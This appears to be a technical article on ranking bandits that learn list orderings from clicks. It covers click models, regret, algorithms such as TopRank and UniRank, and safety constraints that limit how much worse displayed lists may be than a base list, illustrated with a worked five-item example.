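# The price of safety in bandit ranking: how much learning speed a safety constraint costs

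## What does a ranking bandit learn from clicks, and why can learning hurt users?

A ranking bandit is an algorithm that learns from clicks how to order a list of items, such as web pages in a search engine, tours on a travel site or films on a streaming service. At each step, one user arrives, the algorithm fills K positions with items, and the user clicks on some of them or on none. The usual goal is to collect as many clicks as possible over many steps. Zoghi, Tunys and colleagues (2017) adopt this goal in *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models*, but warn that more clicks need not mean more satisfied users.

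The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines does not know which one pays best and can find out only by playing them. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes the general problem as a loop in which the learner picks one of several options each round and observes only that option's reward. The learner therefore has to divide its rounds between exploiting, which means picking the option with the best record so far, and exploring, which means trying another to learn more about it.

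A learner that only exploits can fail badly, as Foster and Rakhlin show with two options. Option 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Option 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, so it is better on average. The learner tries each option once and from then on chooses whichever has the higher average. With probability 1/4, the single trial of option 2 gives 0. The learner then never tries option 2 again, although a few more trials would very probably correct the error. In every later round, it receives 1/4 less on average than it would from option 2.

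Ten items can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, too many to try one by one, so the learner has to use the clicks on some lists to estimate how good the others would be. To do this, it needs assumptions about what leads users to click.

### What a click mixes together

A user clicks an item when they look at its position and find the item appealing. An item's attraction probability, α, is the chance that a user who looks at the item clicks it. A position's examination probability, χ, is the chance that a user looks at that position. The learner usually observes only clicks, so when a user doesn't click an item, it can't tell whether they saw the item and passed it over or never got that far (Yasuda, Nakamura and Nguyen, 2026, *Ranking Bandits for Carousel Interfaces with Observable Browsing Depth*).

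A click model is a set of assumptions that ties examination, attraction and clicks together. In the position-based model, each position has a fixed examination probability, whatever items the list contains. The chance of a click is the product of the two probabilities, and the expected number of clicks on a list is the sum of these products over its positions:

expected clicks = Σₖ χ(k) · α(item at position k)

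In the example used throughout, items 1 to 5 have attraction probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and users examine the five positions with probabilities 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The learner does not know these numbers. It starts from the base list (1,3,2,5,4), a trusted order around which it experiments. As it learns, its current best order becomes the base list.

| Position | Examination probability | Best order: item | Expected clicks | Base list: item | Expected clicks |
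|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.12 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.06 |
| Total | | | 1.90 | | 1.82 |

In the base list, 40% of users click item 3 and 42% click item 2. Item 2 is much more attractive (0.7 against 0.5), but it sits one position lower, which nearly cancels that advantage. If users examined the third position only half the time, 35% would click item 2, fewer than click item 3, and a learner that sorted by raw clicks would keep the wrong order permanently. Missing clicks mislead for the same reason. Item 2 gets no click 58% of the time, and in more than two thirds of those cases (0.40 out of 0.58) the user never looked at the third position.

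More data from the same list does not remove the problem. A click rate of 0.40 in the second position fits an attraction probability of 0.5 and an examination probability of 0.8 just as well as it fits the reverse. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) point out in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* that many sets of parameter values usually account for the same clicks, because the model explains clicks by products of probabilities.

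Moving the items helps. Suppose the learner shows items 2 and 3 in both orders, equally often. Item 2 then gets (0.42 + 0.56)/2 = 0.49 clicks per step and item 3 gets (0.40 + 0.30)/2 = 0.35. The ratio is 1.4, the same as the ratio of their attraction probabilities, because each item has spent the same time in each position. So the learner has to vary the displayed list, the order that a user sees, and some variations will be worse than the base list.

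The cascade model makes a different assumption about examination. It goes back to Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, a study that perturbed the ranking of a major search engine to see how position affects clicks. The user reads from the top, clicks on the first attractive item and stops. A user reaches position k only if none of the items above it appealed, so examination depends on what the list contains. With the best order of the five items, about 1% of users would reach the last position; with the reverse order, about 9% would. There is at most one click, and its expected number is the chance that at least one item appeals:

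expected clicks = 1 − Πₖ (1 − α(item at position k))

*Cascading Bandits* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2015) turned the cascade model into a learning problem. A click carries more information here than in the position-based model, because it shows that the user saw every item above it and found none of them attractive. It gives no information about the items below it.

### Why the best list is the sorted one

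Sorting the items from most to least attractive maximises expected clicks in both models. In the position-based model, swapping two neighbouring items when the less attractive one is on top changes expected clicks by the difference between the two positions' examination probabilities times the gap, which is the difference between the two items' attraction probabilities. This change is never a loss as long as users examine higher positions at least as often as lower ones, so repeated swaps can sort any list without reducing expected clicks. In the example, the base list needs two swaps, each gaining 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 expected clicks, which accounts for the difference between 1.82 and 1.90.

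In the cascade model, the product does not depend on the order of its factors, so only the choice of the K items matters, and the sorted list is one of many equally good lists. In the example, a list of all five items earns 0.99 clicks in any of its 120 orders. Order matters somewhat when only the top positions count. *BubbleRank* (Li, Kveton and colleagues, 2018), for instance, re-ranks ten items and scores only the first five positions. Because the sorted list is optimal in both models, Zoghi and colleagues could look for a single algorithm that finds it without knowing which model the users follow.

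Real users follow neither model exactly. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) studied Thumbtack, an American marketplace where customers look for plumbers, cleaners and other professionals. Some customers contacted two professionals from the same list, which the cascade model rules out, and about 30% of these customers contacted the lower-ranked one first.

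The position-based model still holds in such cases, but the sorting argument works only if users are less likely to examine lower positions, which is usually true. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World*, a 2025 paper on what makes a good search engine, summarises earlier user studies in which the top result drew most of the attention and the results below it drew rapidly less. The steepness of this decline depends on the interface. Yasuda and colleagues used gaze, cursor and click records from 87 people choosing films in carousels to estimate examination probabilities of 1.00, 0.90, 0.85, 0.77 and 0.69 for the first five positions, a much gentler decline than in the five-item example.

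In a grid, examination does not always decline in reading order. In *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025) found that on the results page of the travel site Viator, examination in the second row rose by roughly 10% from the third cell to the fourth. The most attractive items still belong in the most examined cells, but ordering the cells by examination no longer matches reading order.

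### Regret

Regret is the standard measure of what learning costs. It is the number of expected clicks lost so far, compared with always showing the best list:

regret after n steps = Σₜ (expected clicks on the best list − expected clicks on the list displayed at step t), for t = 1, …, n

The measure is cumulative, so it includes the losses along the way as well as the quality of the final list. It stops growing once a learner finds the best list and stays with it, but it grows by the same amount at every step if the learner keeps a fixed imperfect list. Keeping the base list in the example loses 0.08 clicks per step, or 80 clicks after a thousand steps and 80,000 after a million.

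A learner could instead shuffle all five items at random until it knows the best order. A random order puts every item in every position equally often, so each item has an average examination probability of 0.6, and the list gets 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.50 expected clicks. That is 0.40 below the best list, five times the loss of the base list. If the learner needed 1,000 such steps, a number chosen only for illustration, its regret would reach 400 clicks and stop growing. The base list would reach the same total after 5,000 steps, and after a million steps it would have lost 200 times as much.

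Shuffling looks very good by this measure, but the total does not show how the losses are spread across individual users. In the example, the first thousand users see lists that earn on average 18% fewer clicks than the site's existing base list. Of the 120 possible orders, 112 are worse than the base list. The worst, the reverse of the best order, earns 1.10 clicks, 40% fewer than the base list.

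### Starting from a list that is already decent

A ranking bandit in a working product usually builds on an existing ranker. Search and recommendation systems commonly rank in stages, with a first model narrowing a large catalogue to promising candidates and a later one putting these in order. Li and colleagues place their learner at the end of this chain, where there are typically 10 to 20 items left to re-rank. The production ranker, trained on past data, supplies the base list.

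That list is likely to be good but not perfect. Training minimises the average error over many queries, and according to Li and colleagues the resulting rankers do well on very frequent queries and poorly on rare ones. Ranking quality varies on queries of intermediate frequency, called torso queries, which recur often enough for an online learner to gather useful clicks. Petrov and colleagues also point out that a model trained naively on logged clicks favours items that the previous ranker had already put near the top, so old mistakes can carry over into the new ranking.

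A learner that begins by shuffling results, as the algorithms BatchRank and TopRank do, discards what was good about the production ranker's order. The harm to real users is harder to estimate than in the example, because few companies have been willing to try shuffling. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) reports a user study in which average satisfaction was 0.79 with the original search results and 0.65 with shuffled ones. The relative drop is about 18%, as in the example, though the two figures measure different things. Most users still found something satisfactory in the shuffled lists if they were willing to look longer.

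Thumbtack decided against full randomisation. Demsyn-Jones expected visibly poor results to cause significant harm to customers and professionals, and possibly to the company's reputation. Customers who noticed that the order made no sense might also stop trusting it and read the list differently, so the experiment would no longer measure their normal behaviour.

The company instead swapped a single pair of professionals in a search, nearly always two neighbours. In the half of its traffic open to such swaps, the share of visitors who contacted anyone was 0.47% lower than in the other half, and the share who found a match was 0.46% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.09 and 0.14). These results are encouraging for small changes, but the most harmful swap, between the first two positions, made up only about one in eleven of those planned, so a learner that kept experimenting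 at the top of the list could harm users more.

Newer work suggests that tolerance for experiments remains limited. Petrov and colleagues report that live experiments at Viator are scarce and scheduled months ahead, and that the business side can strongly resist setting aside part of a small stream of traffic for exploration. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) finds that adding more exploration to recommendations often brings diminishing returns, and that users with short histories reach saturation first. That study concerns unfamiliar items rather than shuffled lists, so it applies to ranking bandits only by analogy. Still, a new user who sees a bad list has little past experience of the site to weigh against it.

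One response is a safety constraint, which limits how much worse any displayed list may be than the base list. This protects early users, but it also forbids many lists that could have helped the learner quickly find out which items are better. Meanwhile, an imperfect base list keeps losing clicks, 0.08 per step in the example. How much later does a learner reach the best list if it may never show a very bad one?

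## How do learners without a safety constraint find the best ranking?

TopRank, BatchRank, CascadeKL-UCB and UniRank learn the best list from clicks without limiting how bad a displayed list may be, so they provide a baseline for measuring how much a safety constraint slows learning. Their main difficulty is position bias, the tendency of items near the top to get more clicks regardless of quality. The four algorithms handle this bias differently and need different amounts of evidence before they change the order.

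### Shuffling within blocks

*TopRank* (Lattimore, Kveton and colleagues, 2018) treats ranking as a sorting problem with unreliable comparisons. There are L items and K positions, and if L is larger than K, users see only the first K items. The algorithm compares items in pairs and records the pairs whose order it has settled. At first the record is empty, so all items form a single block, which TopRank displays in a uniformly random order.

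In the first round of the five-item example, TopRank is equally likely to display any of the 120 orders. It may display (4,5,2,1,3), which puts the two least attractive items on top and gets 1.26 expected clicks, compared with 1.82 for the base list and 1.90 for the best list. Starts like this are common, since item 4 or item 5 is in the first position 40% of the time.

Suppose the user clicks only items 1 and 2. TopRank looks at every pair of items in the block and counts only those where the user clicked exactly one of the two. The clicked item gains a point on the other, so items 1 and 2 each gain a point on items 3, 4 and 5. No points come from the pair of items 1 and 2, since the user clicked both, or from the pairs among the three unclicked items.

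Let N be the number of informative clicks for a pair so far, and S the lead of one item over the other. TopRank settles the order of the pair once the lead reaches the confidence threshold:

S ≥ √(2N · log(c√N / δ))

Here c is a constant slightly above 3, and δ controls the risk of a wrong decision. Lattimore and colleagues set δ to 1/n for a run of n steps, so the algorithm must be given n in advance. The threshold grows slightly faster than √N, which is roughly how far the lead between two equally attractive items drifts by chance. In a run of a million steps, an item that won every informative click against another would need 34 such clicks to reach the threshold.

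After each step, TopRank rebuilds the blocks by topological sort, a standard way to order items when only some of the pairwise orders are known. The first block contains every item that has not lost a settled comparison. The second contains every remaining item that has not lost to another remaining item, and so on. TopRank fills the positions from the top down, one block at a time, and orders the items within each block at random.

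Items 1 and 5 are the easiest pair to tell apart. If the lead grew at its expected rate, it would cross the threshold after about 80 steps. The table shows one likely course from there.

| Settled so far | Blocks, from the top | Expected clicks | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {1,2,3,4,5} | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 above 5 | {1,2,3,4} {5} | 1.70 | 0.20 |
| Also 1 above 4 | {1,2,3} {4,5} | 1.80 | 0.10 |
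| Also 1 above 3 | {1,2} {3,4,5} | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| All four neighbouring pairs | {1} {2} {3} {4} {5} | 1.90 | 0 |

A single comparison halves the loss, because it keeps the worst item out of the top four positions. Progress is not steady, however, because item 5 then returns to the fourth position and later the third, as no settled comparison yet places it below item 4 or item 3. An item that has dropped off the list can also return when L is larger than K. Even after three settled comparisons, the average displayed list is still slightly worse than the base list.

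### Why uniform shuffling cancels position bias

Every list that TopRank may display has a mirror list in which two items of the same block are swapped. Random shuffling makes the two lists equally likely. For example, swapping items 2 and 3 in (4,5,2,1,3) gives (4,5,3,1,2). In the first list, item 2 gets 0.42 expected clicks and item 3 gets 0.10. In the second, item 3 gets 0.30 and item 2 gets 0.14. Item 3 would look better from the second list alone, but over both lists item 2 gets 0.56 expected clicks and item 3 gets 0.40, which again matches the ratio of their attraction probabilities.

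The argument holds for any pair of mirror lists, so it also holds for the average over all of them. The learner never has to estimate the examination probabilities. In the cascade model, where examination depends on the items above, the comparison favours the better item even more. Users are more likely to keep reading past a weak item than past a strong one, so they examine the better item more often when it is the lower of the two than they examine the worse item when the order is reversed.

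Lattimore and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for each informative click. If item i is more attractive than item j, its expected gain is at least

(α(i) − α(j)) / (α(i) + α(j))

For items 2 and 3 this gives 0.2/1.2, or one point for every six informative clicks. The actual rate while all five items share a block is about one in four, because steps on which the user clicks both items do not count. The proof mainly requires that, when two items swap positions, the more attractive one gets more clicks in a given position than the other gets there, by a factor of at least the ratio of their attraction probabilities. It does not assume the position-based or the cascade model.

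### How much TopRank can lose

This guarantee also limits the regret. Telling two items apart takes a number of informative clicks proportional to (α(i) + α(j))²/gap², multiplied by a logarithm. Each of those clicks costs about gap/(α(i) + α(j)). Multiplying the two leaves (α(i) + α(j))/gap, so halving the gap roughly doubles the loss: the comparison takes four times as long, but each mistake costs half as much. Adding up the pairs gives the regret bound:

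regret after n steps ≤ δnKL² + Σ [1 + 6(α(i) + α(j)) · log(c√n/δ) / (α(i) − α(j))]

The sum runs over pairs where i is one of the K most attractive items and j is any less attractive item. The first term accounts for the chance that TopRank orders some pair wrongly, and it equals KL² when δ is 1/n. The rest is a sum of terms that are each log(n)/gap, ignoring constant factors.

In the five-item example, the bound over a million steps is about 4,400 lost clicks, compared with 80,000 for keeping the base list. The four neighbouring pairs, which have the smallest gaps, account for 62% of the sum over all ten pairs. TopRank therefore loses few clicks separating the best items from the worst, and may lose most of its clicks on items that are nearly equally good.

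The formula is useless when two items are almost identical, because it grows without limit as the gap between them shrinks, even though confusing them loses almost no clicks. Lattimore and colleagues therefore also prove a worst-case bound of order √(K³Ln log n), which does not depend on the gaps. In the example it allows more than 230,000 lost clicks, far more than the first bound, so it helps only when gaps are very small. They also show that for any learner there is some ranking problem on which it loses at least √(KLn)/(16√2) clicks. Even ignoring the logarithm, the two results differ by a factor of about K, and Lattimore and colleagues leave open which is closer to the truth.

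De la Peña and Zou (2020), in *TopRank+*, tighten the confidence threshold by replacing the part that grows with log N with one that grows only with log log N. The regret is still of order log n, because the threshold also contains log(1/δ), and δ has to shrink like 1/n to keep the risk of wrong decisions under control. The change reduces the main term by at most about a third. The threshold also includes a constant for which they give no formula, so anyone implementing the method would first have to find a value for it.

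### Splitting batches

BatchRank, which Zoghi and colleagues published a year before TopRank, also shuffles items to cancel position bias, but it decides about groups instead of pairs. It starts with one batch of all the items, covering all the positions, and explores each batch in stages. In the first stage, it displays every item about 16 log n times. Each later stage is four times as long as the one before, because detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many observations.

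At the end of a stage, BatchRank computes a confidence interval for each item's click rate, a range that very probably contains the true value. If the intervals of some top group all lie above those of the remaining items, it splits the batch in two, giving the top group the upper positions and the other items the lower ones. Both new batches restart at the first stage with their click counts reset to zero. If no split is possible and the batch holds more items than positions, BatchRank drops the items that clearly do not belong on the list.

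In the five-item example with a million steps, the first three stages last 222, 885 and 3,537 steps. If the items' observed click rates exactly matched their expected values, the intervals would overlap too much to split the items after either of the first two stages. BatchRank would therefore shuffle all five items for 4,644 steps and lose about 1,860 clicks before its first split. TopRank, which checks every pair after every step, would have moved item 5 to the bottom after about 80 steps.

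The proven bound is also weaker. It is of order (K³L/smallest gap) · log n, where the smallest gap is the narrowest between neighbours among the K + 1 most attractive items. One close pair therefore raises the bound for the whole list, while in TopRank's bound it affects only its own term. The bound also grows faster with the length of the list, by an extra factor of K². In the example it exceeds 80 million clicks, although users could make at most 5 million in that time. Zoghi and colleagues suspect that their analysis overstates the regret by a factor of K, and they call resetting the click counts wasteful.

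### Ranking by optimistic estimates

CascadeKL-UCB, from Kveton and colleagues, learns from clicks without shuffling. It uses the cascade model, in which a click on the third item counts as a rejection of the first two and an acceptance of the third, and a list without clicks counts as a rejection of every item.

It then ranks the items by optimistic estimates, known as upper confidence bounds (the "UCB" in the name). For an item that users have seen N times and clicked at a rate of ŵ, the estimate after t steps is the largest value q that satisfies

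N · D(ŵ, q) ≤ log t + 3 log log t

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly an attraction probability of q would explain the observed rate. After 1,000 steps, an item with 5 clicks from 10 views gets an estimate of 0.98, and one with 250 clicks from 500 views gets 0.61. The algorithm ranks the item with fewer views higher, and moves it down only if users pass over it often enough. It therefore explores without making random choices.

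Kveton and colleagues prove that when users do follow the cascade model, the regret of this method grows at most in proportion to (L − K) log n, where L − K is the number of items that do not belong on the list. This bound is within a factor of log(1/gap) of the best that any learner can achieve. A longer list makes learning easier, because the learner has fewer items to reject and gets feedback on more items from each user. In their 2015 simulations, with 16 items, a gap of 0.15 and 100,000 steps, regret fell from 358 clicks for lists of two items to 149 for lists of eight.

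Kveton and colleagues also tried displaying the chosen items in reverse, with the lowest estimate on top. With eight positions, the regret fell from 149 to 60. Users who read from the top down gave more feedback on doubtful items, and under the cascade model the reversed order did not reduce clicks. Kveton and colleagues warned that poor items at the top might annoy real users. The model does not count this harm, so a list that helps learning in the model can still be bad for users.

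*Minimax Regret for Cascading Bandits* (Vial, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2022) later settled the worst case for the cascade model. Up to logarithmic factors, CascadeKL-UCB loses at most on the order of √(nL) clicks, and no learner can improve on this for every problem. The length of the list does not affect this bound, because a longer list requires finding more good items but also provides more feedback, and the two effects cancel. TopRank's worst-case bound is larger by a factor of K^1.5, but it also covers users who do not follow the cascade model.

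CascadeKL-UCB has no guarantee for such users. Suppose that users follow the position-based model of the example but examine the third position only half the time, and that early clicks have left item 3 in second place and item 2 in third. The algorithm treats every missing click in the third position as a rejection, even if the user never looked there. Its estimate for item 2 therefore approaches 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, while its estimate for item 3 approaches 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. These estimates support the wrong order, and more clicks reinforce it.

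Experiments from 2017 and 2018 found that CascadeKL-UCB learns quickly but sometimes settles on a suboptimal list. Zoghi and colleagues fitted click models to 60 frequent queries from the Russian search engine Yandex and used them to simulate users. When the simulated users followed the position-based model, CascadeKL-UCB settled on lists that lost at least one click per thousand steps in a sixth of its runs. BatchRank overtook it on average after 2 million steps.

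Lattimore and colleagues repeated the set-up a year later with TopRank. Under the cascade model, CascadeKL-UCB had about a third of TopRank's regret, and TopRank had about a third of BatchRank's. Under the position-based model, TopRank's regret was about 30% lower than BatchRank's. CascadeKL-UCB found very good lists for about two thirds of the queries but kept losing clicks at a steady rate on the others, and its average regret rose above TopRank's after 4 million steps. A site would therefore need millions of searches for the same query before the slower but more robust TopRank had lower regret on average, although on many of the difficult queries it was ahead within a million steps.

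A violated assumption does not always cause trouble. When Kveton and colleagues tested their algorithm with users who could click several items and sometimes gave up early, its regret still levelled off. But those users read from the top down, so the algorithm's estimate of what they had seen was roughly right.

Newer work relaxes other assumptions. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) allows for corrupted clicks, and *Cascading Bandits with Noisy Observations* (2026) proves regret bounds for noisy feedback. Both still assume that users read the list from the top down. Yasuda and colleagues address the guess about which items users saw. Their carousel interface records how far each user browses, so the learner can exclude items that nobody reached from its estimates.

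### Moving between neighbouring orderings

TopRank keeps shuffling two items until it has strong evidence about their order. UniRank instead adopts whatever order the clicks favour so far and then tests that order locally. The idea comes from *Unimodal Bandits* (Combes and Proutiere, 2014), which studies problems where the options form a graph with links between similar options. The paper assumes that every option except the best has a neighbour with a higher expected reward, so a learner can find the best option by repeatedly moving to a better neighbour.

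In the OSUB algorithm, the leader is the option with the best average so far, and the learner tries only the leader and its neighbours. In long runs, the main part of the regret depends on how many neighbours the best option has, and hardly at all on the total number of options. This is useful for rankings, where there are very many options but each has only a few neighbours.

A hill-climbing learner can sort any list by repeatedly swapping misordered neighbours. In the cascade model, however, these swaps do not increase total clicks, so the learner cannot use that total to tell which swaps improve the order. *UniRank* (Gauthier, Gaudel and Fromont, 2022) therefore searches for the best order instead of the highest reward. Like TopRank, it compares items by informative clicks within a shuffled block.

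Each point in UniRank's graph is an ordered partition, a sequence of blocks such as {1,2} {3} {4,5}. UniRank displays a partition by showing the blocks in order and shuffling the items within each one. It builds the leader from the current click leads. The first block is the smallest group of items in which every member is ahead of every item outside the group. UniRank then repeats this step with the remaining items until it has filled the K positions. Any items left over form a final block that users do not see.

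UniRank needs only a lead of any size to rank one item above another. In the first round nothing separates the items, so UniRank shuffles the whole list, as TopRank does. If the user then clicks items 1 and 2, the leader immediately becomes {1,2} {3,4,5}, whereas TopRank would need at least 34 informative clicks to separate any pair. This is risky, because if that first user had clicked only item 5, the leader would have had item 5 alone at the top.

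UniRank corrects such mistakes by testing neighbours of the leader. One kind of neighbour merges two adjacent blocks, so that UniRank shuffles their items together and can compare them again. Another adds one unseen item to the lowest displayed block. For each neighbour, UniRank calculates an optimistic estimate, similar to CascadeKL-UCB's, of how strongly a lower item might beat a higher one. It tests the neighbour with the largest estimate, or displays the leader itself if no estimate is above zero.

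Suppose the leader in the example is {1} {3} {2} {5} {4}, which matches the base list. Of the 40 informative clicks between items 3 and 2, 21 went to item 3. The other neighbouring pairs have as many clicks but much clearer results, so merging {3} and {2} is the most promising test. UniRank then displays (1,3,2,5,4) or (1,2,3,5,4) with equal probability, at a loss of 0.08 or 0.04 clicks respectively. Once item 2 has more of these clicks than item 3, the leader becomes {1} {2} {3} {5} {4}, and only items 5 and 4 are still in the wrong order.

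Some wrong partitions have no better neighbour, so Gauthier and colleagues prove a slightly weaker property. Every wrong partition either contains a block that needs splitting, which shuffling its items will reveal, or has two adjacent blocks with a misordered pair, which merging the blocks will reveal. The learner can find this evidence at its current partition or a neighbouring one, so it cannot get stuck for long. The expected number of steps with a wrong leader is of order log log n, which grows extremely slowly.

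Most of the regret in a long run therefore comes from checking a leader that is already right. In the top K, each item after the first needs to be compared only with the item directly above it, and each item outside the top K only with the item in position K. This makes L − 1 comparisons, whereas TopRank's bound allows for up to about KL. UniRank's regret is of order (L/gap) · log n. This gap differs from the one in TopRank's bound because it also reflects how often informative clicks occur and how much regret a swap adds.

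In the five-item example, the main term of UniRank's bound is roughly 950 clicks over a million steps, compared with about 4,400 for TopRank's bound, though UniRank's bound has a further term of unspecified size. Part of the difference may come from the proofs. Gauthier and colleagues think TopRank's bound might fall to order (L log L/gap) · log n under UniRank's assumption that the best K items all differ in attraction. When some of those items are equally attractive, UniRank's bound rises to order (LK/gap) · log n, the same as TopRank's.

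In simulations from 2022 with up to 10 million steps, UniRank clearly beat TopRank when the top items differed in attraction. In the other settings, UniRank had less regret than TopRank during the first million steps and no more at the end. UniRank also does not need to know the run length in advance. TopRank lost more clicks when Gauthier and colleagues gave it a run length that was far too long.

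UniRank has no safety constraint, but it explores fairly cautiously late in a run. Once the leader is correct, it only merges neighbouring positions or tries a new item in the last position. It still learns quickly, which suggests that small local changes do not inherently slow learning. However, the first users may see a fully shuffled list or one based on a few lucky clicks. Li and colleagues criticise earlier click-model learners, including TopRank, for exploring by placing possibly irrelevant items high on the list, and the same objection could be made to UniRank's early rounds.

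## What counts as a safe ranking, and how are violations counted?

Whether a fully shuffled list is unsafe depends on the site's safety rule. The four main rules in the literature all compare the learner with a trusted baseline, which in ranking is the initial base list. Three are per-list constraints, which every displayed list must satisfy. The first counts misordered pairs, the second compares expected clicks, and the third compares the items themselves. The fourth rule is a cumulative constraint on the total reward so far, so good rounds can offset bad ones.

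### Counting misordered pairs

Li and colleagues define safety by the order of the items. Two items form a misordered pair if the less attractive one ranks higher. Let M(R) be the number of misordered pairs in a list R, and let R₀ be the initial base list. Every displayed list Rₜ must then satisfy

M(Rₜ) ≤ M(R₀) + K/2

In the five-item example, the base list (1,3,2,5,4) has two misordered pairs: items 3 and 2, and items 5 and 4. Adding K/2 = 2.5 gives a limit of 4.5, so a displayed list may have at most four misordered pairs out of ten. Of the 120 possible orders, 49 meet this limit. TopRank begins by shuffling all five items, so it would exceed the limit on 59% of its early steps.

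The violation count is the number of steps on which the displayed list breaks the rule:

V(n) = number of steps t ≤ n with M(Rₜ) > M(R₀) + K/2

In 2018, Li and colleagues counted violations over the first 100 steps of simulations with ten items per query and click models fitted to Yandex data. TopRank had between 57 and 84, depending on the click model, BatchRank had between 60 and 83, and CascadeKL-UCB had about 24. BubbleRank, their own algorithm, had none in the whole experiment. *Exploration of Unranked Items in Safe Online Learning to Re-Rank* (2023) extended safe re-ranking to items not yet in the list, again without violations in its experiments.

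The allowance of K/2 comes from the design of BubbleRank, which swaps at most K/2 pairs of neighbours in one list, rather than from a measurement of what users tolerate. How much it restricts the learner varies with the length of the list. With two items, the rule allows both orders whatever the base list is. With ten items and a perfect base list, it allows up to 5 misordered pairs out of 45.

The rule also excludes nothing when the initial list is bad enough. A five-item initial list with eight misordered pairs, such as (5,3,4,1,2), has a limit of 10.5, so every order passes, including the reverse of the best one. Even with five misordered pairs, the average for a random order, 106 of the 120 orders pass. In general, every order passes once the initial list has at least K(K − 2)/2 misordered pairs, which is 40 for ten items. The limit also depends only on the initial list, so it doesn't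 tighten as the learner improves. In the example, the learner may still show lists with four misordered pairs after it has sorted its base list perfectly.

### Comparing expected clicks

A site that cares mainly about clicks can set a floor on the expected clicks of each list. If r(R) is the expected number of clicks on a list and ε is the fraction that the site is willing to lose (most papers call it α), the per-round reward rule is

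r(Rₜ) ≥ (1 − ε) · r(R₀)

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) studies this rule for actions whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) applies it to a learner that handles several related tasks at once. Neither paper covers ranked lists, but the definition applies to them unchanged.

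The tolerance determines whether the click floor or the pair-count limit is stricter. The base list in the example earns 1.82 clicks, so a tolerance of 10% sets the floor at 1.638. Only 31 of the 120 orders reach that floor, and all of them are among the 49 that meet the pair-count limit. At a tolerance of 18%, 63 orders reach the floor, including all 49 that meet the pair-count limit.

These figures assume the position-based model. In the cascade model, the order of the five items does not affect expected clicks, so the reward rule excludes none of the 120 orders, even with a tolerance of zero. The pair-count rule excludes the same orders in both models because it depends only on which items are more attractive.

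The cumulative rule applies the same floor to the running total:

Σₛ r(Rₛ) ≥ (1 − ε) · t · r(R₀), summed over s = 1, …, t, for every t from 1 to n

In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) motivate the constraint with a fictional company that needs its cash flow and cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. They call the difference between the two sides of its inequality the budget. The learner may take a risk only if the budget will stay at or above zero.

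With a 10% tolerance, each display of the base list adds 0.182 clicks to the budget. A list that earns 1.50 clicks uses 0.138, so one display of the base list offsets this. The reverse of the best order earns 1.10 clicks and uses 0.538, which requires three displays of the base list to offset. A learner could therefore show the worst order to every fourth user without breaking the rule.

A learner that satisfies the per-round rule also satisfies the cumulative rule with the same tolerance, because the per-round inequalities add up to the cumulative one. The converse does not hold, as the example of the fourth user shows.

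Two variants change what the learner has to match. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) lets the baseline's reward vary from step to step, for instance because different users arrive, and sums those rewards over the actual sequence. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) replaces the percentage with an additive allowance of logarithmic size. This is much stricter in long runs, since a 10% tolerance in the example permits a total shortfall of 182,000 clicks over a million steps.

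### Matching items one to one

Katariya, Kveton and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Exploration using Interleaving*, compare the displayed items with the baseline items individually. A displayed set is safe if there is some one-to-one matching between the two sets for which

number of displayed items at least as good as their baseline partners ≥ (1 − ε) · K

They mostly work with ε = 1/K, so at most one item may be worse than its partner.

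Suppose a site has three positions and its baseline shows items 1, 2 and 3. The set {1,2,5} is safe because only item 5 is worse than the item it replaces. The set {1,4,5} is unsafe because items 4 and 5 are both worse than the items they replace. How much worse an item is doesn't matter, so replacing item 3 with item 5 is as acceptable as replacing it with item 4.

The rule also ignores order. In the five-item example, every displayed list contains the same items as the base list, so each item can be its own partner and all 120 orders pass. This follows from the problem Katariya and colleagues study, choosing ten films out of 200, where the reward is the sum of the items' values regardless of position. They leave position bias to future work. The rule is useful for deciding which items to show, but it gives no protection when a learner only reorders a fixed set.

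### Two lists that earn 1.50 clicks

The lists (5,1,2,3,4) and (1,5,4,3,2) show how much the rules can differ. The table compares them with the best order, the base list and the reverse of the best order. The cumulative rule can't be applied to a single list in isolation, so for that rule the table gives how many times the base list must be shown first to build up enough budget.

| List | Misordered pairs | Expected clicks | Pair-count rule | 10% per-round reward rule | 10% cumulative rule: base-list displays needed | Item-matching rule |
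|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2,3,4,5) | 0 | 1.90 | passes | passes | 0 | passes |
| (1,3,2,5,4) | 2 | 1.82 | passes | passes | 0 | passes |
| (5,1,2,3,4) | 4 | 1.50 | passes | fails | 1 | passes |
| (1,5,4,3,2) | 6 | 1.50 | fails | fails | 1 | passes |
| (5,4,3,2,1) | 10 | 1.10 | fails | fails | 3 | passes |

Both lists get 18% fewer clicks than the base list, so both reward rules treat them alike. The pair-count rule accepts only the list with the worst item on top, because moving item 5 past four better items creates four misordered pairs, while reversing the last four items creates six.

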